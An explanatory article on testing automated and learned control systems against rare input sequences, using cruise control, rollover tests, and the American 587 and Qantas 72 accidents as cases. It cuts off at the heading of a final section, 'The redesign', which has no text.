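# Testing learned and automated control systems against rare extreme input sequences

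## Which input sequences standard tests leave out

Testing a control system against rare extreme input sequences means looking for ordered series of commands, sensor readings and outside forces that cause an aircraft, wind turbine, robot, car or other automatically controlled machine to fail even though it has passed its standard tests. Those tests, set by rules or common practice, apply one input or a short fixed pattern and measure the response. A machine in service receives inputs one after another for hours or years, and a sequence of them can do damage that none of them would do alone.

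### Cruise control as a closed loop

A controller is the program or learned network that reads measurements and commands and decides what the machine does next. A learned controller owes its behaviour to training on data or in simulation; in a conventional one, an engineer has written out the rules. Murray and Åström (2019), in *Cruise control*, work through a familiar conventional example. Their model car weighs 1,600 kg, drives in fourth gear and should hold a speed of 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The controller reads the speed v and sets the throttle opening u, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the rule

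u = 0.5 × (20 − v) + 0.1 × z

where z is the speed error added up over time, a number that the software stores. On a level road at the right speed the present error is zero, so the whole throttle opening, about 0.17, comes from z.

The controller and the car form a closed loop, because the throttle changes the speed, the speed changes the next sensor reading, and that reading changes the throttle. The input sequence is everything that reaches this loop during a drive, in order: the slope of the road from second to second, gusts of wind, the driver's presses on the set-speed button, and the speed sensor's readings, whether correct or not. A disturbance model gives the assumed probabilities of the inputs that the environment can produce, such as how often hills of each steepness occur and how long they last.

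### Four ways a sequence does harm

A single large input, such as a gust or a hard control movement, can load a part beyond its strength. Aircraft designers guard against this by using a limit load, the highest they expect in service, and an ultimate load, usually 1.5 times the limit load. Standard tests cover this kind of harm best because one large input is easy to specify and apply.

An input can also arrive while the machine is still responding to the last one. The United States road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had to account for this when it chose a rollover test. *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program; Rollover Resistance* (2003) describes its trials with four sport utility vehicles under various loads. In the J-Turn, a steering machine turns the wheel one way only; in the Fishhook, it turns the wheel and then reverses it. NHTSA timed the reversal for the moment when the vehicle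 leans furthest. Vehicles rock at different natural rates, so a reversal on a fixed schedule could coincide with one vehicle's maximum lean but not another's. NHTSA left the J-Turn out of the ratings because it added nothing useful to the Fishhook. An established standard test, the double lane change, was even less useful. No vehicle tipped up while it kept to the prescribed path, and the one that tipped up most readily in the other manoeuvres scored best, because agile vehicles do well in the lane change. One vehicle scored better after the testers put ballast on its roof.

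An input of ordinary size, unlike the violent steering in a Fishhook, can also do harm through its timing. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models over more than 1,200 miles and concluded that all seven can enlarge a speed change as it passes from car to car. They then drove seven identical cars behind a leader, which slowed by 6 mph. Because each car's response was the next car's input, the disturbance had grown to 25 mph by the end of the column, and the last car's cruise control switched itself off.

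Whether such a disturbance grows depends on how often it repeats. Gunter and colleagues model each car with an equation that sets its acceleration from the gap and the speed difference, both read with a short delay, and they give one set of values as an example of an unstable system. When the equation is solved with those values, a speed swing that repeats every 20 seconds grows by about 15 per cent at each car, so 6 mph becomes roughly 16 mph after seven cars. The same 6 mph swing repeated every 5 seconds shrinks to little more than 1 mph at the first car. A test with a single follower would show only the 15 per cent growth, which looks harmless. Road data from a 2015 luxury electric car also suggest that growth depends on the disturbance. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, judged the car's cruise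 control unstable but still found disturbances that a column of moderate length would damp.

An input can also cause harm because of a value the software has stored from earlier inputs. In Murray and Åström's cruise control, that value is z, the running sum of speed errors. On a 6-degree hill, the model car needs about 94 per cent of full throttle to hold its speed, leaving almost none to regain the speed it lost at the foot of the hill. The throttle reaches its limit, the error persists, and z keeps growing, which control engineers call windup. If the road then levels off, the oversized sum keeps the throttle open, and the car exceeds its set speed until errors of the opposite sign have reduced z. A level road is a mild input, and it does harm here only because the hill came first. The usual remedy feeds the difference between the commanded and actual throttle back into z, which quickly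 resets it.

Software failures in general depend on history in the same way. *Testing Event Sequences*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, says that in failure reports involving sequences of events, the failure generally depended on whether one event had happened at any point before another, not just immediately before it.

Many small inputs can wear out a structure. Metal that easily carries a load once may crack after a million repetitions. Engineers therefore count the load cycles in a recorded history and convert them to a damage-equivalent load, the constant load range that would cause the same fatigue damage. The controller's own commands also load the machine. A controller that quickly corrects every small error may track its target well but shorten the life of a bearing or a blade, and a ten-minute test would not reveal the damage.

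### Rare, extreme and adversarially chosen inputs

An extreme input has a magnitude far outside the usual range. A rare input has a low probability under the disturbance model. An adversarially chosen input is one that a person or a search program picked because it makes the controller fail. It may be neither extreme nor especially rare.

An extreme input can be harmless. When the model car meets a 4-degree hill, the throttle goes from 0.17 to almost fully open, but the speed error stays below 1 metre per second and the car is back at its set speed after 20 seconds. Adversarially chosen inputs can also fall within everyday conditions. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, restricted their search program to the range of situations on which the controller had trained, and it still found failures. Testers who look only for large inputs would miss the 20-second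 swing in the column of cars and spend their time on hills that the controller climbs without trouble.

### Why nobody can test every sequence

Suppose a tester allows the road only three slopes (uphill, level and downhill) and lets the slope change once a second for 50 seconds. There are 3⁵⁰ possible drives, or about 7 × 10²³, and a simulator that ran a million drives a second would need some 23 billion years to finish them. Each further second triples the count, and a real machine has many more than three input levels, takes several inputs at once and runs for much longer than 50 steps. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists this growth among the main reasons such systems are hard to check, since a failure is a path through time and the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the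 run.

A tester can run far fewer tests by covering every order of small groups of events instead of every order of the full set. Ten events, each occurring once, have 3,628,800 possible orders, but NIST publishes a set of 14 tests in which any three of the ten appear in every possible order, with other events allowed in between. This set is a good substitute for testing every full order if failures depend on the order of two or three events. It doesn't address the spacing between events, their size or their repetition, which are the factors that matter in the Fishhook, the column of cars and fatigue.

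### What random testing proves

An alternative is to draw sequences at random from the disturbance model and count failures. If the true failure rate is p per run, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so n runs without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence, 300 runs without a failure rule out a rate above about 1 in 100, and 3,000 rule out a rate above about 1 in 1,000.

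Standard tests need many episodes to find rare failures. Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, and in the median case the finished controller fell once in about 110,000 episodes. A 95 per cent chance of seeing even one fall requires more than 300,000 episodes, which is more than the training itself used. In practice testers often stop far earlier. After 30,000 episodes there is still about a 76 per cent chance of having seen no fall, and the controller then looks as if it never falls. Their search program needed about 33 episodes to find a fall in the median case. Finding one fall is easier than measuring how often falls occur, but importance sampling, which draws dangerous inputs more often than they occur and reweights the results, also reduces the number of episodes needed to measure the rate.

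However many runs there are, the bound also holds only for the disturbance model that generated them. Three thousand failure-free drives over the gentle slopes of a flat country provide no evidence about mountain roads. A subtler mistake is to give each input the right probability but get the sequences wrong. Suppose the tester knows that each of the three slopes occurs a third of the time on real roads, and draws the slope for each second of the drive independently. Any given 20-second stretch will then be uphill throughout in only about one in 3.5 billion drives. Real hills last longer than a second, so the long climb that winds up the cruise control is common on the road but practically absent from the test.

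### Three families of method and the simulation gap

Testers can't run every sequence or rely on luck, so they have to choose which ones to run. Structural load and fatigue analysis calculates the forces that a given sequence puts on each part and compares them with what the part can bear, once or over its lifetime. This shows whether the structure would survive that sequence, but it only covers sequences that somebody has already thought of.

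Simulation-based stress testing runs the closed loop under a disturbance model. *Adaptive Stress Testing* presents one version, in which a learning program steers the runs towards the most likely path to a failure. The aim is to find which failures are probable enough to worry about.

In adversarial input search, a search program or trained network, called the adversary, chooses inputs within stated limits to try to make the controller fail. The goal is to find out whether any permitted sequence, however improbable, makes the machine violate its requirements.

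Falsification is the search for an input sequence that violates a written requirement. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes, in the context of ships, that this method yields counterexamples but no formal proof of correctness. A search that finds no violation therefore proves little. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), such searches also tend to settle on a single failure, either the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored, so an engineer who fixes that failure may still know nothing about similar ones.

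Most of these searches also take place in a simulator. The difference between a system's behavior there and in reality is the simulation gap, which roboticists usually call the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) surveys its sources and remedies. *Fail2Progress* (2025), a study of robots that learn from their failures, lists its causes in practice: real cameras that are less accurate than simulated ones, delays and flexing joints that the simulator models only in part, and inaccurate object shapes and contact physics.

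Sequences make the gap worse, because a small error in one response changes the next command, which changes the next response. *Physical AI* (2026) states as a general rule that a closed loop amplifies any gap. In the column of cars, a simulator that leaves out the 0.1-second sensor delay in the example above predicts that the 20-second swing of 6 mph will grow to about 13 mph after seven cars instead of 16. An error like this can hide a real failure, and an overestimate can produce a failure that exists only in the simulator. *Physical AI* recommends checking whether the simulated motion is at fault by replaying the same series of commands in the simulator and on the real machine and comparing the responses.

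## American Airlines Flight 587: repeated rudder reversals

On 12 November 2001, an American Airlines Airbus A300-600 lost its fin, the upright part of the tail, about 90 seconds after takeoff from John F. Kennedy airport in New York. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no fatigue damage in the fin and no manufacturing fault that had contributed to the break. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) attributes the break to the way one of the pilots moved the rudder, the hinged rear part of the fin that turns the nose left or right.

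A pilot made these inputs. The autopilot was off for the whole flight, and ground tests on another A300-600 showed that only pedal presses could have produced the recorded rudder movements. But the same movements would have put the same load on the fin if a program had made them, and this fin design had passed the required load tests.

### Seven seconds of pedal inputs

The aircraft was climbing behind a Boeing 747 and twice met its wake, the turbulent air behind a large aircraft. The first encounter was mild. At the second, at 9:15:51, the first officer turned the control wheel hard to the right and pressed the right rudder pedal, then the left, right, left and right over the next seven seconds. The NTSB counts five pedal movements. *Yaw Maneuver Conditions*, a rule that the FAA, the US aviation regulator, issued in 2022, counts four reversals, which excludes the first press.

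Each press of a rudder pedal turned the nose and made the aircraft move partly sideways through the air. The sideslip angle is the angle between where the nose points and where the aircraft is going. The flight recorder did not record this angle, so the investigators calculated it from other readings.

| Time | Rudder | Sideslip |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15:53.2 | 11° left | about 4° left, just after a peak of 5° |
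| 9:15:56.8 | 10.2° left | about 7° left |
| 9:15:58.4 | 10–11° right | 11–12° right |

The rudder angle stayed about the same while the sideslip more than doubled. Right rudder makes an aircraft slip to the left. Each time the rudder reversed, the aircraft was still slipping from the previous pedal press. While a pilot holds the rudder to one side, the loads from the rudder and the sideslip push the fin in opposite directions and partly cancel, but after a reversal they push in the same direction. At 9:15:58.4 the right rear attachment of the fin broke, and the other attachments failed almost at once.

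The wake alone would have disturbed the aircraft very little. When the investigators simulated the wake without any control movements, the bank angle changed by about 10° and the sideslip stayed below 2.5°.

The NTSB gives three reasons for the first officer's behaviour: his tendency to overreact to wakes, airline training that may have encouraged large rudder inputs, and very sensitive pedals. At 135 knots, full rudder took 65 pounds of force and 4 inches of pedal travel. At 250 knots, about the speed of the accident, it took 32 pounds and 1.2 inches, and 22 of those pounds were needed just to start the pedal moving. The rudder rolls an airliner indirectly, by producing sideslip, so the aircraft can keep rolling one way after the pilot has pressed the opposite pedal. The FAA thinks this delay can confuse pilots into reversing the pedals repeatedly. The pilot then acts as the controller in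 a closed loop, where each late response prompts the next input.

### Limit load, ultimate load and the single rudder input

An aircraft's structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation. It must also carry the ultimate load, which is the limit load multiplied by a safety factor of normally 1.5, for at least three seconds without failing. An engineer from the regulator told the NTSB's public hearing that an aircraft should meet its limit load once in its life and never meet its ultimate load.

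A sideways gust was the most demanding design case for the rear attachments of the A300-600's fin. It set the limit load at a bending moment of 861,650 newton-metres at the base of the fin, and the ultimate load at 1.5 times that, or about 1.29 million. In a 1986 laboratory test, Airbus loaded a structurally identical fin until it broke at 1.68 million newton-metres, 1.95 times the limit load. The fin on Flight 587 broke at between 1.58 and 1.84 million newton-metres, or 1.83 to 2.14 times the limit load.

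The fin therefore broke at about the load predicted by the laboratory test, well above the strength that the rules required. Investigators confirmed this by pulling on three rear attachment fittings from other fins. The fittings broke or were seriously damaged at loads between 893 and 953 kilonewtons, close to the 905 at which the fitting in the 1986 test had failed. The weakness was in the list of manoeuvres that designers used to calculate the limit load.

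The rule on rudder manoeuvres, section 25.351 of title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), describes a single full rudder input. While the aircraft is flying straight, the rudder suddenly moves to its stop. The nose swings out to a peak sideslip angle (the overswing), typically 1.5 to 1.6 times the steady angle at which it then settles. The rudder returns to neutral from that steady angle. The rule therefore does not include any rudder movement at the peak sideslip or any opposite rudder input.

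Experts at the hearing disagreed about how much this mattered. An Airbus loads manager said that returning the rudder to neutral from the overswing, or moving it fully once each way, would produce loads "a little bit higher" than those under the rule. The regulator's engineer said that nothing since 1953 had suggested the design loads were too low. But he added that alternating inputs at the right frequency could make the sideslip build up until it overloaded the aircraft.

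The load test had covered only one input, but pilots had taken the rules to guarantee much more. Every airliner has a design manoeuvring speed, and the regulator's handbook for pilots stated that below this speed no combination of control movements should overload the aircraft. The manager of American's A300 training standards told the hearing that he had believed this applied to alternating full rudder too. He had also expected the rudder travel limiter, which reduces the available rudder angle as speed rises, to prevent any damage.

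### Why repeated reversals add up

A simple oscillator shows how a push of constant strength can produce a growing response. The numbers below are an illustration and do not describe the A300. A weight on a spring moves from side to side, with damping that takes energy out of each swing. It obeys the equation

x″ + 2ζωx′ + ω²x = ω²u

Here x is the deflection, ω sets how fast the weight swings, and u is the push, which is always +1 or −1. The damping ratio ζ is 0.2, or 20 per cent of critical damping, which is the least damping that prevents overshoot. Deflection is measured in units of the static deflection, the distance the weight would move under a push applied very slowly, so under a steady push of +1 the weight settles at x = 1.

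If somebody applies the push suddenly, the weight arrives at x = 1 with speed and swings past. A weight that starts at rest at a distance d from its settling point first stops at a distance r × d on the other side, where

r = exp(−πζ / √(1 − ζ²)) = 0.527

The first push starts the weight at a distance of 1, so it peaks at 1 + 0.527 = 1.53. This happens to be within the 1.5 to 1.6 range for an airliner's overswing.

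Now the push reverses at that peak. The settling point jumps to −1, and the weight is suddenly 2.53 away from it instead of 0.53. It swings through −1 and stops 0.527 × 2.53 = 1.33 beyond it, at a peak of 2.33 on the other side. The same step applies to every later reversal, so the size of each peak follows from the one before:

xₙ₊₁ = 1 + r(1 + xₙ), starting from x₀ = 0

| Input | Peak (× static deflection) | Share of the ceiling |
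|---|---|---|
| First push | 1.53 | 47% |
| First reversal | 2.33 | 72% |
| Second reversal | 2.75 | 85% |
| Third reversal | 2.98 | 92% |
| Fourth reversal | 3.09 | 96% |
| Reversals without end | 3.22 | 100% |

The ceiling is the value at which successive peaks are equal, so setting xₙ₊₁ = xₙ gives (1 + r)/(1 − r), or 3.22. Each reversal moves the peak a little under half of the remaining distance to the ceiling, because larger swings lose more to damping.

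The size of the swings also depends on when the push reverses. If it reverses twice as often, the weight soon settles into swings of only about 0.4 times the static deflection. Reversing at the peaks produces the largest deflection that a push of this strength can cause. This can be proved for the oscillator because the deflection at any moment is the sum of the contributions from all earlier pushes. A push to the right adds to a rightward deflection if it came during the last half-swing, subtracts from it if it came during the half-swing before that, and so on alternately. The sum is greatest when every push has the sign that adds, which requires a reversal every half-swing, at the peaks. No other sequence of pushes between −1 and +1 can take the weight beyond 3.22.

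### Reversals on other flights

Flight 587 remains the only catastrophic accident that the FAA attributes to rudder reversals, but the regulator lists four other events.

| Flight | Highest load on the fin (× limit load) |
|---|---|
| Interflug, Airbus A310, Moscow, 1991 | 1.55 |
| American 903, Airbus A300-600, Florida, 1997 | 1.53 |
| American 587, Airbus A300-600, New York, 2001 | 1.83–2.14 |
| Provincial Airlines, Dash 8, Newfoundland, 2005 | below 1 |
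| Air Canada 190, over Washington state, 2008 | 1.29 |

The Interflug pilot used only about a third of full pedal travel. His aircraft stalled repeatedly after an abandoned landing, and its speed varied widely. The same pedal inputs that did little at low speed loaded the fin beyond its ultimate load at high speed. The flight recorder data also show a second high load, 1.35 times the limit load.

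American 903 stalled while levelling off, and its crew struggled to control it for about 34 seconds. The FAA counts eight rudder reversals. The 1.53 figure is for the first reversal that the recorder captured fully, and later ones probably also exceeded the ultimate load, according to the NTSB. The airline inspected the fin that summer, reported no damage and kept the aircraft in service. Nearly five years later, after the loss of Flight 587, another inspection found separated layers in the material around one attachment hole, an area visible only with the pin removed. In later laboratory tests, the fittings from this aircraft still reached their design strength. The FAA believes both aircraft survived only because their fins were stronger than the rules required.

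Pedal design probably affected how often the fin exceeded its limit load. On the older A300B2/B4, full rudder took 125 pounds of pedal force at any speed, and Airbus knew of no such event in 9.8 million flight hours. The A300-600, which had lighter pedals, had four in 6.7 million hours, three of them with pedal inputs. These are small numbers, and training and chance may account for some of the difference.

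### Three reversals as an ultimate load

The new rule, section 25.353, keeps the old single input in force and adds a longer sequence. The designer assumes that the pilot presses one pedal fully, holds it until the aircraft reaches its overswing, and then presses the other pedal fully. The pilot reverses the pedals again at each of the next two peaks and returns them to neutral at the peak after the third reversal. The designer must calculate the loads at every speed from the lowest at which the aircraft remains controllable with one engine out up to the design cruising speed. The rule took effect in January 2023 and applies to new designs with powered rudders.

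In 2013, a working group of manufacturers and regulators had proposed three reversals. Data from all the manufacturers in the group showed that the maximum sideslip grows little after the third. The table for the oscillator shows why, since the third reversal brings the peak to 92 per cent of the ceiling and a fourth would add only 4 percentage points. A single reversal would leave more than a quarter of the possible deflection untested.

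The FAA treats the result as an ultimate load because it expects such sequences to be very rare, so the designer does not multiply it by 1.5. In the oscillator, that factor would raise the required strength from the peak of 2.98 to 4.47, far above 3.22, the maximum that any sequence of pushes could produce. Omitting the factor also removes the margin it provides for errors in the load calculation. The rule allows the sequence to bend the structure permanently, provided the aircraft can still fly on and land safely.

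Airbus and the aircraft maker Textron Aviation wanted the requirement to cover one rudder reversal instead of three. They argued that reversals are rare, that the accident aircraft was unusual, and that a single reversal would cover every other known incident. They feared that requiring three could make aircraft heavier or force undesirable changes to their control systems, and argued that better training would achieve more.

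The FAA replied that loads keep rising after the first reversal and that all five events had involved several reversals. Its own account of the Provincial Airlines flight mentions only one. On training, the FAA cited a worldwide survey of airline pilots that it had sponsored in 2006. Many of the pilots did not know to avoid rudder reversals, even after specific instruction, and the Air Canada event happened after manufacturers and airlines began warning against them. As for weight, the FAA expected most manufacturers to comply through software. It estimated the total cost at about $1.07 million over ten years for four new aircraft models.

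The recorded loads partly support the manufacturers, because no event except Flight 587 went far beyond 1.5 times the limit load. But the recorder on American 903 missed part of the sequence, and a rule that covered every event except the fatal one would be hard to defend. The oscillator results also suggest that requiring strength for one reversal would have changed little. Under the old rule, a single push with the safety factor already requires strength for 1.53 × 1.5 = 2.29. One reversal, treated as an ultimate load, would require 2.33, and three would require 2.98. On a real fin, the first reversal would add more, because it also reverses the rudder's own load, which then adds to the load from the sideslip.

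Airbus also suggested that manufacturers could comply by installing a monitor that warns the pilot about improper rudder use. The FAA refused because pilots have made these inputs when startled and busy, and a warning would depend on those same pilots reacting well to it.

### How control software changes the load

Control software can reduce the load by limiting how far the rudder moves, which shrinks every peak in proportion, or by adding damping. Doubling the oscillator's damping to 40 per cent of critical lowers r to 0.254 and the peak after three reversals from 2.98 to 1.67. Most airliners have a yaw damper, an automatic system that makes small rudder movements to counter any swing of the nose. On the A300-600, a pilot who held the pedal against its stop could cancel the damper's commands. The NTSB simulated the accident with a damper that the pilot could not override, and found that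 the damper reduced the sideslip from alternating full inputs but did not prevent it.

The FAA's *Rudder Control Reversal Conditions* (2022), which explains how to apply the rule, lets manufacturers include the effects of such systems in their load analysis. The analysis assumes that the yaw damper is working and that a fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers translate the pilot's inputs into rudder movements, is in its normal mode. The system must usually be active in flight, and the crew must have a procedure to follow if it stops working. If the crew would not notice the loss, its probability must be below 1 in 1,000. The manufacturer then applies the pedal sequence to the aircraft and software together. Unless its own analysis supports other values, it assumes that the first pedal movement takes no more than 0.2 seconds and each full reversal 0.4 seconds. It may also treat these movements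 as instantaneous. The software may allow the rudder less travel on a reversal than on the first input, which reduces the calculated load.

Manufacturers do not have to combine the three reversals with a system failure, because the FAA considers reversals improbable enough on their own. This reasoning is sound if failures and reversals are independent, but a failure can provoke reversals. In November 1999, the rudder trim of an A310 ran away while the autopilot was flying. The aircraft lurched sideways when the autopilot disconnected, the crew made alternating rudder inputs, and the load reached 1.06 times the limit, according to a list of events that the NTSB obtained from Airbus. The failed part did not protect the fin, but the event shows that failures and reversals are not always independent.

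The European regulator, EASA, covers system failures in a separate rule, CS 25.302, which bases the structure's required safety factor after a failure on the probability of that failure. The factor must stay at the full 1.5 for fairly likely failures but can be lower for very improbable ones. A manufacturer that relies on software to limit loads must therefore show how often the software could fail, as well as how well it works.

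The three reversals are a scripted worst-case sequence. Experts work out in advance which inputs would do the most harm, and every new design has to withstand them. As in NHTSA's Fishhook test, each reversal is timed to the machine's own peak response. The script takes only a few calculations per speed, and two manufacturers can compare their results. Its weakness is its assumptions, such as full pedal every time, a nearly constant speed and reversals exactly at the peaks. One can prove that no sequence is worse for the oscillator, but that proof doesn't cover an aircraft whose software changes its response with speed and sideslip. Smaller or differently timed inputs could be worse for such an aircraft, and finding them would take an automated search.

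## Qantas Flight 72: sensor spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its flight control computers twice pushed the nose down. The computers responded as designed to a harmful input sequence from a faulty sensor unit, whereas the harmful rudder inputs on Flight 587 came from a pilot. The event injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. The fullest account is *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

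### Two minutes of false readings

The aircraft had three air data units. Each sent the computers its own readings of airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too high, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

At 12:40:26 local time, unit 1 began mixing brief false values, or spikes, into its data. The autopilot disconnected, the captain took over, and false stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding. The computers filtered out almost all the spikes, but at 12:42:27 the computers moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down, and the nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon. The movement threw almost everyone without a fastened seat belt against the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. A second, weaker pitch-down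 followed at 12:45:08, and the crew landed at Learmonth in Western Australia 47 minutes later.

Unit 1 had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, so it sent some other quantity as the angle of attack. Nobody found out why. The ATSB's interim report, *In-flight upset* (2009), describes how engineers took the unit apart, subjected it to rapid changes of temperature and vibration, and exposed a similar unit to radio interference at about 2.5 times the design level. They found nothing that explained the spikes.

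### How the computers chose an angle of attack

For most measurements, the computers used the median of the three units' values, which a single wrong value can barely affect. The position of the sensors made this unsuitable for the angle of attack. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft flew partly sideways, both right-hand sensors could be wrong in the same way, and the median would then be one of the wrong values. The designers therefore used the average of values 1 and 2, and added checks to catch errors in either. In simplified form, the rules were:

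1. Compare the three values with their median 25 times a second. If one differs by more than a set threshold for more than a second, stop using that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. If value 1 or 2 differs from the median by more than a threshold, even briefly, hold the last good angle and use it for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the hold ends, take the average of the current values 1 and 2 once, without comparing them with value 3 and without limiting the size of the change.
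4. At all other times, use the average of values 1 and 2, but limit how fast the result can change.

Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could rely on a stored angle while manoeuvring, so the computers had to take a fresh value before starting another hold. That value was usually safe, because the computers would already have rejected the unit if the error had lasted one second.

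Airbus later reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation. The true angle was 2.3°, and the timeline below starts with the first spike.

| Time | Unit 1 | Flight control computers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | First spike begins | Detect the difference, store 2.3° and start the hold |
| Before 1 s | First spike ends | Keep unit 1 in use, because the error was too short to disqualify it |
| By 1.2 s | Second spike begins | Continue to use 2.3° |
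| 1.2 s | Second spike still present, at 50.6° | End the hold and accept the average of 50.6° and 2.3°, about 26° |
| 1.2–1.6 s | Second spike continues | Use 26° and command the nose down |
| After 1.6 s | Correct again | Return gradually from 26° to 2.3° |

In the last row, the limit on the rate of change made the error worse. This safeguard normally softens the effect of a false reading, but here it delayed the return to the correct one. The nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's sidestick had no effect.

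Two automatic protections against a high angle of attack produced the command. One moved the elevators by 4° and the other by 6°, close to the most they could do together. A larger spike would have done less harm, because the computers switch to a fallback mode without the 4° protection when the average reading exceeds 30°. With unit 2 reading 2.3°, any spike above 57.7° would have triggered that switch, so a tester who tried only the most extreme values would have underestimated the danger.

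Airbus could not reproduce the second pitch-down with a single hold. The scenario that matched the recorded elevator movements was longer, with at least four spikes and two holds.

Duplicate computers did not prevent either pitch-down. Each of the three primary computers had two channels that checked each other, and separate teams had programmed them. This guards against a programming error by one team, but the fault was in the specification that both teams used. The channels disagreed during the first pitch-down because they read the sensors at slightly different moments. Control passed to other computers that ran the same algorithm, and one of them commanded the second pitch-down.

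Other limits reduced the harm. Below 500 feet, the 4° protection acted only if the false angle lasted two seconds, by which time the computers would have rejected the unit. The 6° protection worked only above 0.65 times the speed of sound, far faster than an airliner flies near the ground. After two pitch-downs the computers were in the fallback mode, which prevented another as strong as the first. The Boeing 737 MAX's automatic trim, by contrast, could act repeatedly on one wrong sensor.

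### Why single-spike tests could not reveal the fault

Suppose a tester sends one spike from unit 1 and tries every possible height and length. A spike below the threshold changes the average only slightly. A higher spike starts a 1.2-second hold, after which the computers take a fresh value. If the spike lasts up to a second, it is over before the hold ends. If it lasts longer, the computers reject unit 1 before the hold ends and then use the average of units 2 and 3. A complete set of single-spike tests would therefore have found no failure. The same reasoning applies to a reading that jumps to a wrong value and stays there, or one that drifts steadily away.

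Two spikes get past both checks because neither lasts long enough to disqualify the unit, and the second is present at the one moment when the computers do not compare the three values. The second spike does not have to start exactly 1.2 seconds after the first, as long as it is present at that moment.

To count how many tests the second spike adds, suppose the tester uses a grid of 20 spike heights, 24 durations from 0.04 to 0.96 seconds, and 50 gaps between the spikes, from 0.04 to 2 seconds.

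| Spikes per test | Calculation | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 × 24 | 480 |
| Two | 480² × 50 | 11.5 million |
| Three | 480³ × 50² | 276 billion |

At five seconds a test, the two-spike grid would take 667 days to run in real time. The grid covers only one measurement from one unit in one flight condition.

But a tester could have found the fault without running the whole grid. Under the simplified rules above, about 21 per cent of the grid's combinations of durations and gap put the second spike at the end of the hold. If half the possible heights for each spike are large enough to matter, about 5 per cent of all two-spike tests would expose the fault, and a tester who ran 100 of them at random would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding it. These percentages depend on the grid, which was chosen with the benefit of hindsight. A tester who allowed only gaps of several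 seconds would find nothing. Still, the calculation suggests that the main obstacle was the decision to test one spike at a time. NIST's event-order tests would not have helped, because both events here are the same.

### The correction that introduced the fault

Airbus began with the algorithm from its smaller A320, which had no hold. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were briefly wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected unit 1, which was correct. Airbus added the hold, among other changes, to solve this problem. It then tested the new version on the situation that had caused the problem and repeated earlier tests to check that nothing else had broken. EASA told the ATSB that an authority would not normally look closely at this kind of change.

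Airbus's safety assessment of the flight control system ran to more than 2,000 pages. It covered the danger that later occurred, a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, but identified only one possible cause, two units sending similar wrong values at the same time. Airbus calculated that this would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Airbus had also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could handle them.

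Safety analysts look for such causes in two ways. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences. The manufacturer of the air data unit had not listed repeated spikes. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but had seen very few on any one flight. In a fault tree analysis, analysts start from the dangerous outcome and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. This depends on somebody thinking of the right combination.

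The ATSB thinks the engineers could probably have found the fault by systematically checking every type of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially at the transitions between modes. It accepts that this would be difficult for an entire flight control system but considers it more justifiable for a small change or a critical function. It could not establish how much of this checking Airbus did in 1991 and 1992.

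Airbus already had the means to run the decisive test, since it later reproduced the pitch-downs with a simulation tool from the aircraft's development. But it had no reason to try two spikes with that spacing. The ATSB doubts that the automated safety analysis tools available in 2011 would have led Airbus to that test, because they started from known failures and handled mainly simple ones. Falsification does not need a list of known failures. A tester could start from a requirement, such as no nose-down command while two units agree on a normal angle, and have a search program vary the false values from the third unit.

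### What 28 million flight hours show

A330s and A340s flew more than 28 million hours between 1992 and 2009, and Flight 72 was the only known case in which false angle-of-attack values from one unit caused a nose-down command. From this, the ATSB calculates a rate below 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. Certification guidance allows up to 10⁻⁷ per hour for a failure with hazardous effects, the second most serious of four levels, so the ATSB concludes that the aircraft met the requirement.

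One event is weak evidence for a rate. If such events occur independently and at a constant rate, one in 28 million hours is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as high as 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is above the permitted maximum. Even with no events, the 3/n bound would have been 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. Airbus's own target for this failure was 10⁻⁹, and supporting that from service experience alone would require 3 billion hours without a case.

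The fault could appear only while a unit was sending repeated spikes, which happened in hardly any of those hours. Investigators know of three flights on which it happened, all on Qantas A330s. In September 2006, the same unit on the same aircraft caused false stall warnings for half an hour without affecting the flight path. On Flight 72, the spikes lasted about 50 minutes. In December 2008, a crew switched off a different unit's air data after 28 seconds. In total, the spikes lasted less than an hour and a half, during which the computers commanded two pitch-downs. These are small numbers, but they suggest the software was likely to fail once a unit behaved this way.

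The low rate across the fleet therefore came mainly from the reliability of the air data units. It might have risen if Airbus had fitted a new model or if the existing units had deteriorated with age. The software flaw was present throughout, and the same sequence would have produced the same command on the first day of service. Years of safe flight show only that the sequence was rare in the conditions of those years.

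### The redesign

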